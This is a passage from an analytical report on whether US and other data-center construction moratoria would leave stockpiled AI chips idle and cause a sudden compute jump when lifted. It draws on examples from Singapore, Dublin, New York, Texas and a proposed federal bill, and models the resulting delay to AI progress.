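At the slower rate, a six-month delay costs about 18% of the purchase price in lost value and interest. A company might accept that loss, especially if it expects chips to be scarce or more expensive later. Shilov reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the next fiscal year, so the computing power a dollar buys may not increase steadily.

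Sometimes one company pays for the chips and another has to provide the building. In some of Oracle's largest contracts, customers pay for the GPUs in advance or supply their own. Oracle put the value of this hardware at $75 billion in 2026. If an Oracle building were late, the customer would have money tied up in chips it could not use. Oracle would have less reason to hold back chip orders than if it had borrowed the money itself.

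### Old chips that still earn money

The table may be too pessimistic about old chips. Magouyrk said that when GPU contracts came up for renewal in Oracle's latest quarter, existing or new customers took the capacity at prices 20% higher. Most of those GPUs were at least four years old. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, Nvidia said customers were fully using its installed chips, including the Ampere generation from 2020.

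One deal from October 2026 looks less favorable. In *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, Downing (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent is renting 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from Oracle for five years. That works out to about $1.60 per chip per hour, an estimated 43% less than the standard rate for an H100. Neither company has said which chips these are, and a customer renting so many for so long can expect a discount. The comparison still implies a standard rate of about $2.80 an hour for the H100, a four-year-old design, at a time when rental prices were rising.

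Microsoft's withdrawal from a deal with Oracle seemed to show the opposite. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had declined to renew its contract for Oracle's AI computing and had been turning off the capacity over several months. Microsoft had used the capacity for conversational search in Bing, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Winds Down Oracle AI Capacity Used for Bing, Bloomberg Reports* (2026).

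Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story, cites unnamed people familiar with the decision. They said the capacity had become less useful because it no longer met Microsoft's specifications, and that it used older Nvidia chips. The chips' age was therefore probably part of the reason, but they did not say it was the whole reason, and Microsoft was reviewing billions of dollars of such partnerships at the time. Oracle replied that demand for its older GPUs remained strong.

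Both companies could be right. Microsoft had newer chips and particular requirements, while another customer might gladly take any working chip, including an old one that its first customer no longer wants.

Oracle's renewals, though, were for chips in working data centers. As Cape Fear Advisors point out, owners rarely move or dismantle a rack once it is installed, so a renewal sets a price for an hour of computing rather than for a chip. The customer is also paying for a building and a power supply, which an idle chip lacks. If those are scarce, much of the 20% premium may be due to them.

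The market for uninstalled older chips looked much weaker. In the quarter to October 2025, sales of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, were only about $2 billion of the company's $57 billion total revenue, even though customers were fully using the Hoppers they had. Nvidia had moved most of its production to Blackwell by then, which explains part of the drop. But a company choosing chips for a new data hall will usually want the ones that do the most computing with the available power.

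### What a longer shortage of buildings would change

Chipmakers kept producing while Microsoft lacked powered buildings. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. It expects total revenue of nearly $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Blackwood (2026) in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. But Nvidia's customers were opening new data centers throughout that year, so their orders are weak evidence of what they would do if they couldn't open any.

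Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers would keep production going for a time. They rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $279 billion in July 2026, mostly to secure memory, and had apparently reached $390 billion by November. All but $12 billion of the July total falls due by January 2029. A company with such obligations can't easily halve its output when customers hesitate, and it might offer discounts or longer payment terms to keep them buying.

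Nvidia's lease guarantees suggest that customers would eventually stop buying chips they had nowhere to put. The company would be unlikely to risk up to $105 billion on one site if it expected them to keep buying. The first premise of the overhang objection is therefore most plausible in the early months of a freeze, while suppliers are still filling existing orders and buyers hope for a quick end. It becomes much less plausible once buyers expect to wait a year or more.

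The second premise, that owners keep the chips and that the chips stay useful, is stronger. A chip that has spent two years in a warehouse computes as fast as it did when it left the factory. It is worse only relative to newer chips, which matters more to a company deciding whether to buy it than to one that already owns it. Better software can also increase its output. Nadella said that software improvements alone had in some cases given Microsoft 5, 10 or perhaps even 40 times as much output from a given family of models for the same money and power. Many such improvements would also work on stored chips.

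Some owners could not easily sell their chips in the meantime. Cape Fear Advisors report that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, another cloud company, forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. These companies would still have to make their loan payments, with no income from the idle chips. If one defaulted, its lenders might sell the chips to someone who had power.

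How many of the stored chips ran after a freeze would depend on how much power arrived with the new buildings. If power were plentiful, owners would have good reason to run all their chips, since the old ones would already be paid for. If power arrived gradually, they would have to choose between the stored chips and new ones that could do perhaps twice as much computing per megawatt, and some of the stored chips might never be used.

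## Moratoria that took effect in Singapore, Dublin and the United States

Several governments have already restricted data center construction, usually to protect power grids, water and land rather than out of fear of AI. How large an overhang can get depends partly on where companies take their projects during a restriction and how quickly building picks up afterwards, and these cases provide evidence on both. Singapore is the most useful case because its pause has ended and companies have had years to respond.

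### Singapore's pause and the quotas that followed

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *EDB and IMDA Launch Pilot Data Centre Call for Application* says the government did this because data centers use a lot of land, water and energy, and their growth had to fit the country's climate commitments. Companies already authorized to build could still do so, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

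In July 2022 two Singapore government agencies announced a pilot scheme in which companies could apply for permission to build data centers. The agencies received more than 20 bids, as Mingtiandi's *Singapore Picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in Data Centre Pilot Programme* reports. A year later they provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders: the US companies Equinix and Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk and TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

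The Singapore Economic Development Board (2023) promised more capacity soon, partly for AI, and the agencies hoped to allocate it within 12 to 18 months. The second round took longer. It offered 200 megawatts, with more available to applicants who adopted green energy, and stayed open until March 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore Launches Application Process for 200MW of New Data Centres*. The agencies said they would judge each application on its value to Singapore's economy and its commitment to sustainability.

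These amounts are small. By Nvidia's estimates for its Ohio site, 80 megawatts would run about 30,000 GPUs. Oracle delivered more than 800 megawatts in a single quarter of 2026, while Singapore's two rounds together offered 280 megawatts in the nearly seven years after the pause began. The data centers open even later, because an award is only permission to build.

The end of the pause therefore did not set off a surge. A company that had stored chips for use in Singapore would have had to win one of four awards in 2023 and then build a data center, or wait for the second round. This is good evidence against the objection's third premise, that a restriction ends quickly enough to release stored chips together. It is much weaker evidence about whether companies would store chips at all, because few companies were buying AI chips in large numbers in 2019 and those that wanted to build could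 do so elsewhere.

### Leakage to Malaysia and beyond

Technology companies turned to alternatives such as the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, according to a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). This is leakage, in which a blocked project or its chips move to a place without the restriction.

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, points out in an Asterisk article that computing capacity in the region kept growing during Singapore's pause. She also notes that Microsoft, Google and Amazon have together committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

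We can't tell from those commitments how much construction the pause displaced. Building in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo. Some of the projects would have gone to Malaysia anyway, and others serve local customers. Purser's example shows that building continued in the region, but not that every project Singapore turned away was built elsewhere.

Purser expects a US moratorium to have the same result. Companies would build in countries with weaker environmental standards or, if only Democratic-leaning states took part, in more loosely regulated parts of the United States. AI development would slow down a little at most, and the United States would lose the influence that comes from hosting the data centers.

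People who oppose construction freezes can argue both that a freeze moves data centers elsewhere and that it creates a compute overhang, but these arguments weaken each other, because chips already running in Johor are not stockpiled for later use.

The earlier example of a developer whose compute would have grown fivefold, from K to 5K, can show how strong this effect is. Let *L* be the share of the missing chips that the developer manages to run elsewhere during the freeze. Its compute then reaches K(1 + 4*L*) by the end. Suppose, as the worst case, that all the other chips exist, stay useful and start up together on the day the freeze ends. Compute then jumps by a factor of

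5 / (1 + 4*L*)

| Share of blocked chips running elsewhere | Compute at the end of the freeze, compared with no freeze | Largest possible jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.0 times |
| 25% | 40% | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 60% | 1.7 times |
| 75% | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 92% | 1.1 times |

If just a quarter of the chips are installed elsewhere, the largest possible jump is half as big.

### Grid connections around Dublin

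Ireland restricted data centers without formally banning them. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told the grid companies to judge each new data center by whether the local grid was already strained, whether the site could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its consumption on request. Most of the country's data centers are around Dublin, where the grid operator EirGrid indicated that new ones were unlikely to get a connection before 2028.

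During Dublin's moratorium, data centers that already had connection agreements could still increase their electricity use up to the agreed limits. The industry's consumption rose faster than almost any other on the Irish grid. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, data centers used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024.

In December 2025 the regulator published a new policy requiring each new data center to provide generation or storage that matches its demand, on the site or nearby, and to cover at least 80% of its yearly consumption with additional renewable electricity from within Ireland. Developers can build again, but they must first arrange the generation or storage. Some will do this sooner than others, so their data centers are unlikely to open all at once.

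Singapore limits how much companies can build, and Ireland makes building slower and more expensive. In his study of overhang in other technologies, Heninger expected some limits to remain after a ban ended, for political reasons. Singapore and Ireland also kept restrictions because neither had solved the physical shortage that led to them.

### New York's pause on permits

New York became the first US state to impose a statewide moratorium on July 14, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) sets out its terms. The state's environmental department must stop processing certain permits for data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already judged the application complete. Local governments can still issue their own permits. The order exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing,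 research, education or medical care.

The pause lasts until another state agency finishes studying how data centers affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline (Foley & Lardner, *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests for grid connections in New York, more than 8 of which arrived in 2025. It has delayed far less, nearly 1 gigawatt according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026). Companies often request a grid connection years before they need an environmental permit, and some will never build. Companies that already need the permit can use the pause to work on local approvals.

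New York also seems unlikely to return to its old rules. The order requires officials to consider making data centers pay for grid upgrades in advance, help fund clean energy and contribute to an insurance pool. In June the legislature passed a bill that would go further, with requirements for data centers as small as 1 megawatt. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul in early December.

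### The Texas freeze and Maine's veto

The Texas freeze affects much more capacity. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete. The grid operator, ERCOT, was by then considering requests for 474 gigawatts, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). About 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Abbott complained in his letter to the regulators (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) that some data centers had not answered a compulsory survey of their water and power use.

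Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in June that about 311 of the 410 gigawatts of requests then on ERCOT's list would never become working capacity, according to a summary of their article on the Chinese site Huxiu. An audit that removed these requests could even help the serious projects, since ERCOT would no longer have to plan for projects that won't be built.

At first the freeze applied only to the grid, so a developer with enough money could still install gas turbines and generate its own power. On September 21, Texas also stopped issuing permits from its environmental agency. According to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), this extended the freeze to data centers' on-site power plants. In October, Oregon similarly stopped issuing air and water permits until July 2027.

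The Texas freeze is the most likely of these restrictions to leave chips idle, because it can affect sites that are nearly finished. Their owners may now be unable to get power from either the grid or their own turbines. Barkin and colleagues consider a long freeze at the environmental agency the biggest risk to their forecast of US construction, because they expect Texas to provide close to 30% of the capacity the country adds in 2028.

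It is unclear how long the freeze will last. ERCOT was aiming to file its audit report on December 10, but the report does not restart permitting by itself. Barkin and colleagues think that if permitting restarted around then, some developers could fit the delay into their schedules. If the state waited for its legislature to pass new rules, the freeze could last eight months to a year.

ERCOT might also approve many projects at once. In June it adopted a system for assessing large users together instead of one by one, and it planned to announce the first classifications on August 7. It postponed the announcement because of the audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). When the process resumes, many projects could learn at the same time whether they can go ahead. They would still be finished at different times, since some have completed buildings and others only have land.

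Maine almost had a statewide moratorium before New York did. Both chambers of Maine's legislature passed a bill in 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The veto made little difference to AI because the ban would have affected less than 5 megawatts of capacity, according to Huxiu's summary of SemiAnalysis's count.

### More than 300 local bans

Towns and counties have been far more active than states. They adopted more than 300 temporary or permanent bans from 2023 through June 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most date from 2026. The researcher Michael Bommarito, whose survey Davis and Olson use, counted 173 new moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025.

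These bans have delayed very little construction. In October Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis published an estimate that they were likely to delay three projects with a combined capacity of about 2.3 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027, so the delayed capacity equals about 6% of that year's expected additions. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* brought the estimate to a wide audience, and *The Economist* also cited it.

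About 21 gigawatts of planned data centers were in places with a moratorium, not counting the freeze on environmental permits in Texas. Barkin checked each project and found that most were unaffected, because the ban didn't cover the site, didn't block a permit the developer still needed, or would run out before the developer needed that permit. For example, a new zoning moratorium doesn't stop a developer that already has all its local approvals, or a twelve-month ban one that won't need a permit for eighteen months.

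Many bans also apply where no developer has proposed a specific project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments imposing these bans in advance to give officials time to write rules. Such a ban may deter future developers, but it does not delay an existing project.

The estimate has risen since September, when Barkin put the delayed capacity at 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20. The forecast for 2027 is also disputed. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) reports that the investor Brad Gerstner expects only about 25 gigawatts to be built that year, but dismisses this as a hunch. If Gerstner is right, the three projects would equal 9% of the year's additions, which is still a small share.

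### Why other counts are so much larger

Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* puts delays and cancellations in the first quarter at $130 billion. These sums seem impossible to reconcile with three delayed projects.

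Part of the difference is a matter of units. At Epoch AI's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt, including hardware, $68 billion would pay for about 1.5 gigawatts and $130 billion for about 3. If the announced sums exclude hardware, they would pay for three times as much capacity. A few very large projects can also make up most of a dollar total. Oracle's delayed campus in New Mexico is a $165 billion project, which is more than either quarter's total.

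Data Center Watch counts projects that met local opposition of any kind, including ones that never faced a moratorium, while Barkin counts only capacity that a moratorium is likely to delay. If a developer withdraws a proposal after an angry public meeting, Data Center Watch adds the project's full announced value to its total, even if the proposal had no financing and the developer then builds in the next county. Its figures are therefore a better measure of how strongly people object to data centers, while Barkin's are a better estimate of how much less compute AI companies will have.

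Barkin's figures are the relevant ones for overhang, and even they probably overstate the number of idle chips. A large company that has ordered chips for a delayed site can often send them to its other data centers. This is also leakage, although the chips may never leave the country. Moving chips between sites should get easier if buildings become more plentiful. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count 60 gigawatts of data centers under construction and suggest that the shortage could move from buildings to chips. A company short of chips has no reason to keep them in storage while it waits for a delayed site.

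### Why a whole country is different

All these restrictions left companies plenty of other places to build. Singapore is a city-state beside a much larger neighbor, and the US bans cover scattered towns, counties and states. If the entire United States stopped building, companies would have to find room abroad for far more capacity than Singapore turned away.

That would be hard, judging by Purser's own figures. She cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 over five years, an increase of 2.3 gigawatts, compared with the 38 that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. Gulf governments and others could speed up their plans if American companies offered money, but finding the power and constructing the buildings would still take years. In the first year or two of a national freeze, the share of blocked chips running elsewhere might therefore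 be low, near the top of the table, where the possible jump is largest.

A national freeze might also end more abruptly. Singapore and Ireland brought building back slowly because they were still short of land or power. A government that had stopped construction to slow AI could lift every restriction at once. Local grids would still limit how fast new sites could open, as they do in Texas now. But builders could quickly finish sites that were partly built when the freeze began, and in the autumn of 2026 about three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 busiest states was already under construction.

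## A US federal construction freeze and the hardware it would leave idle

Governments in Singapore, Ireland and several US states restricted data centers to protect grids, water and land. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction across the United States, and the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders presents it as a "reasonable pause" in AI development itself. The bill comes closest to the freeze that the overhang objection is about.

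### The bill's prospects

Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on March 25, 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. About a month later, LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026) still listed no cosponsors. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors. Neither chamber has passed it.

The bill's chances improved in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. On November 17, a group of current and newly elected House Democrats gathered outside the Capitol to call for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The House version went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, whose likely next chair is Frank Pallone of New Jersey. In July, Pallone threatened a nationwide moratorium if his party regained the House, according to Siegel's *Pallone plots data center crackdown*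 (2026).

The bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who expects a similar proposal in the new Congress but can't tell how much support it will get. President Trump, whose administration has pushed for more data centers, could veto any such bill that passes.

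Edwards describes a bipartisan alternative, the GRID Act, which would bar new data centers of 20 megawatts or more from connecting to the grid. A developer with its own power plant could presumably still build, so the act would mainly make data centers more expensive.

### What the bill would stop

The Senate text defines an AI data center in two ways. A site of any size counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and its design allows either 20 kilowatts per rack or liquid cooling. Nvidia's standard racks meet both design tests, so a large new site for current AI chips would meet the second definition even if its owner claimed it was for another use.

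From the day the bill became law, construction could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. Singapore, by contrast, let companies go ahead if they already had authorization. The ban also covers upgrades to existing data centers. The bill does not define an upgrade, but it treats server racks as part of a data center, so replacing old racks with better ones would probably qualify. Replacing a broken part with an identical one might count as maintenance.

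The freeze has no end date. To lift it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that expressly end it and also:

- require the federal government to review and approve AI products before their release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it produces with the public;
- ensure that new data centers don't raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them.

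Congress might argue about such a list for years. But a later majority could repeal the whole act without meeting any of the conditions, because no Congress can bind the next one.

The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, or equipment containing them, to any country without comparable laws if the buyer wanted them for AI data centers or large-scale AI work. Hardly any country is likely to have such laws at the start. Many AI chips go from factories in Asia to their buyers without passing through the United States, so the department would also have to apply the ban to chips made abroad, as it already does with some of its export rules.

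### How the clauses affect a stockpile

The export ban is meant to stop the leakage that weakened earlier restrictions. If it worked, chips that American companies couldn't install at home would not end up running in Malaysia, and more of them would sit idle. But the ban would also remove most of the foreign customers whose orders might have kept the factories busy, leaving Nvidia with few buyers who could legally run its AI chips.

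The ban on upgrades would similarly have two opposing effects. Owners could not replace old chips with new ones, so each new chip would be more likely to go into storage, but owners would also have less reason to buy new chips.

Because the freeze has no end date, companies have even less reason to buy chips and store them. Even if a company knew the wait would be two years, it would do much better to buy its chips later. If it doesn't know whether the wait will be one year or six, it will probably cancel whatever orders it can.

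AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* recommends a "time-bound" freeze to give states and utility regulators time to write rules. It argues for federal action because developers respond to local opposition by moving to the next district, as one project did when it moved across the state line after meeting resistance in Memphis. The institute cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, although the bill sets no time limit. A fixed end date would make stockpiling more attractive, because a company could order chips to arrive just before the freeze ended.

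There might be no way to know how large the stockpile was. The bill requires the Energy Department to report every quarter on each data center's water, energy, emissions, noise, finances and jobs. It does not require a count of chips or any reporting on warehouses, though the department could add to the list.

### Counting the idle stock

If no new capacity opens, the idle stock after a freeze of length *T* is

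S(T) = S₀ + ∫₀ᵀ [ q(t) − x(t) − r(t) ] dt

Here *q* is the rate at which factories deliver chips to American buyers, *x* is the rate at which those buyers export them, and *r* is the rate at which they install new chips in place of old ones. S₀ is the stock of chips that buyers had received but not yet switched on when the freeze began.

S₀ is large even in normal times, because installation takes months and deliveries are growing quickly. Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated computing power. It estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. It inferred the 4 million difference by assuming a lag of about three months between sale and use, not by counting idle chips.

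Each new chip installed in a full data center replaces an old one. If the owner keeps the old chip, it joins the idle stock, but it adds less computing power to that stock than the new chip would have if left unused.

### More computing from the same power supply

Compute can grow during a construction freeze if the law lets operators replace old chips, because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, with computing power equivalent to 103,000 H100s. Two years later it had 1.9 gigawatts, with computing power equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Each gigawatt therefore provided about 0.5 million H100-equivalents in 2023 and 0.9 million in 2025. The machines OpenAI added during 2025 provided about 1 million per gigawatt, twice the 2023 figure.

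These figures depend on rounded power disclosures and do not measure OpenAI's actual output. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that the estimates combine OpenAI's power figures with the specifications of the chips Nvidia was selling.

Data on the largest sites point to a similar rate. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven. Computing per watt at these sites has therefore grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, or doubled roughly every two years. An owner who filled a 100-megawatt hall with 50,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 could have had 100,000 there by replacing the chips in 2025, if the cooling was adequate.

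Replacing old chips can help only to a limited extent, though, because the chips now running are so new. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 each year. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity is less than a year old and only 9% is more than two years old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because they would make so little difference.

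Replacing old chips could absorb a useful share of new ones, but not most. If owners replaced every chip more than a year old with one that did twice as much computing per watt, the replacements would use about a quarter of the year's chips. Total compute would rise by about 30%, compared with 230% in a normal year.

### A twelve-month freeze in numbers

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a nationwide freeze that begins on January 1, 2027 and lasts exactly a year.

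If computing capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 become about 53 million by the end of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Applying that share gives 40 million running in the United States when the freeze begins, with another 10 million delivered and awaiting installation.

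SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts of capacity to open in 2027, more than the roughly 30 gigawatts that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need, by Epoch AI's estimate. If computing per watt keeps improving by 1.4 times a year from what OpenAI added in 2025, each gigawatt opened in 2027 will hold about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, and all 38 will hold about 80 million. Some of these would come from the chips already awaiting installation, and factories would have to deliver the other 70 million during the year. Without a freeze, the compute in operation would triple, from 40 million to 120 million H100-equivalents.

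| Millions of H100-equivalents | Output continues and owners keep every chip | Output falls by half | Owners export most chips or use them as replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awaiting installation at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivered during the freeze | 70 | 35 | 70 |
| Exported | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Installed in place of older chips | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| **Idle after 12 months** | **80** | **45** | **24** |
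| Running when the freeze ends | 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Running if every idle chip then starts | 120 | 85 | 72 |
| Size of the jump | 3.0 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| The same jump in months of normal growth | 12 | 8 | 4 |

In the last column, each new chip does twice as much computing per watt as the one it replaces, so owners scrap 8 million H100-equivalents and install 16 million in their place.

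The inputs are rough. For most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, the high end is about twice the low end. If only 25 gigawatts were due to open in 2027, as Brad Gerstner expects, the largest jump would be 2.3 times rather than 3.

The Sanders bill doesn't fit any of the columns well. It forbids most exports and probably most replacements, so the last column describes a looser law that stops only new buildings. The bill would also reduce output by more than the middle column assumes once buyers lost patience. If they took deliveries for three months at the year's average rate and then stopped, the idle stock would reach about 27 million and the largest possible jump would be 1.7 times, or about six months of normal growth.

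The effect of a freeze would depend largely on a few buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They have more cash than most companies, so they could afford to hold chips for a while, and they have the bargaining power to postpone orders.

### Faster growth but no more compute

Even in the worst column of the table, compute reaches only 120 million, the same as it would have been on that date without a freeze. The same limit applies to any construction freeze, because nobody can run more chips than factories have made. Compute can grow faster after a freeze, but unless the freeze leads someone to make extra chips, the total at any later date can't be higher than it would have been otherwise.

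Suppose that without a freeze, compute would have kept tripling, from 120 million at the start of 2028 to 360 million at the start of 2029. After a freeze in 2027, it would start 2028 at 40 million. If it somehow caught up by the end of the year, it would have grown ninefold in twelve months, but only to the same 360 million.

Someone who worries mainly about how much compute AI developers have should therefore see no loss from a freeze at any date. The overhang objection matters to people who worry about the speed of change. How a ninefold jump would affect capability and risk needs a separate argument.

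The ceiling has a few exceptions. A government alarmed by the delay might subsidize new chip factories. Companies that bought nothing in 2027 might have twice as much to spend in 2028, when a dollar would buy more computing. But a factory that was half idle for a year can't make up the lost output later unless it has spare capacity. Epoch AI also notes that AI infrastructure spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so greatly accelerating production would require dramatic changes to the economy. Stored chips might also outlast chips that had been running, but this would matter only years later.

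The ceiling also holds only if the freeze does not lead to more power being available. If a power shortage would have left chips idle even without a freeze, and companies used the freeze to build extra power plants, more chips could run afterwards than if there had been no freeze. This is one reason to take preparation during a freeze seriously.

### How fast the chips could start up

The table's jumps are calculated as if every idle chip starts on the day the freeze ends. But a data center that needed three more months of work on January 1, 2027 would still need about three on January 1, 2028. If builders resumed where they left off, the sites due in 2027 would open over 2028, in roughly the same order and at the same pace.

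In that case the stockpile would hardly matter. The same 38 gigawatts would open in 2028, when the newest chips would provide about 3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Owners could fill the space with new chips, adding 115 million H100-equivalents for a total of about 155 million, or with the 80 million in storage, for a total of 120 million. They might use some of the old chips to save money or because factories were slow to restart, but compute would then grow more slowly.

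Stockpiled chips speed up the recovery from a freeze only if buildings and power become available faster than factories can fill them with new chips. Catching up completely in 2028 would require space for the 80 million stored chips and another 240 million new ones, or nearly 120 gigawatts of added capacity in one year. Canary Media reports that all American data centers used nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025. That averages about 36 gigawatts, less than a third of what builders would have to add.

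Different sites would be ready at different times:

- **Finished halls.** If power were available, these could start within three to five months, the usual time for fitting out a hall and installing the racks.
- **Partly built sites.** Most would need between several months and a year, plus the time to bring back crews that had found other work. This group would be large, since builders had already started on most of the capacity due in 2027.
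- **Empty land.** The fastest builders need a little under two years, provided that their power equipment arrives on time.

Power equipment often takes longer to get than the building takes to construct. An investors' memo, Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), gives a lead time of more than 160 weeks for transformers, which convert incoming power to a voltage the site can use. A company that ordered one on the first day of a one-year freeze would still have two years to wait when the freeze ended. Developers who generate their own power need gas turbines, which they also have to order well in advance, and the others have to wait for a grid connection. According to a model of data center investment in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives, and projects lose much of their value while they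 wait for permits and grid connections.

Companies could still use the freeze to buy land, design buildings, apply for permits and order transformers. The bill's definition covers equipment and structures on connected sites under common ownership, so a company probably couldn't build a power plant beside its own unfinished data center. It might still pay a utility to build one elsewhere, or to strengthen the grid nearby.

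Preparing power is also much cheaper than storing chips, because a power plant finished during the freeze could sell its electricity to the grid and switch to supplying a data center later. Unlike a chip, the plant would not be out of date in three years. According to an analysis by the bank ING, reported by Semafor, the power and storage that developers are building for themselves can support local energy systems.

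A longer freeze would therefore leave more power ready but fewer useful chips. After six months, owners might still have most of their chips, but few sites would have more power than when the freeze began. After four years, the transformers and power plants could be ready, but few people would have kept buying chips, and the ones in storage would be several generations old. The worst case is probably a freeze of two or three years with a believable end date, because companies would have time to prepare power and could schedule chip deliveries for the last few months. They would still have to put up the buildings after the freeze ended.

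How quickly data centers opened after the freeze would also depend on how it ended. If Congress met the bill's conditions, communities could reject individual sites, and developers would have to find union labor and show that they weren't raising anyone's electricity bill, so data centers would open gradually. If a new majority repealed the act because it feared losing to a foreign rival, it might waive other permits as well, and developers with half-built sites would resume work at about the same time.

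### How much time a freeze would buy

Critics of the bill have argued that even a year's freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. Existing data centers would keep running, and companies would spend their money on getting more out of them or preparing power for later.

By a rough calculation, a one-year hardware freeze would delay growth in effective compute by about seven months. Training compute for leading models has been growing about fivefold a year. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, better algorithms contribute another factor of 2.8, so effective compute normally grows about 14-fold a year. With hardware frozen and algorithms improving as before, it would grow only 2.8-fold in a year, which normally takes a little under five months.

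The delay could be shorter, because a freeze limits total compute but not the share that goes to frontier developers. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI labs at Meta and SpaceX add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of what was running worldwide. These companies could get more compute for training by outbidding other users and by serving fewer customers. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. A developer that doubled its training compute in these ways would cut the delay to about four months.

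But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute. If algorithmic progress slowed to half its usual rate and the developer found no extra compute, the delay would be nearly ten months. So "a few months" is a fair estimate if companies adapt well, but most of a year is also possible.

A longer freeze might delay AI progress much more. In one run of the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI research, growth in compute for training and experiments stops permanently at the start of 2027. This delays the first AI that can fully automate coding from 2030 to 2039. In the model, growing compute for experiments accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, so progress slows more and more as the freeze goes on. If growth instead stops at the start of 2029, the same milestone arrives 2.2 years after that date, compared with 1.2 years without a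 freeze. The exact dates deserve little trust, but the comparison suggests that a freeze causes less delay if it begins when AI is already close to automating its own development.

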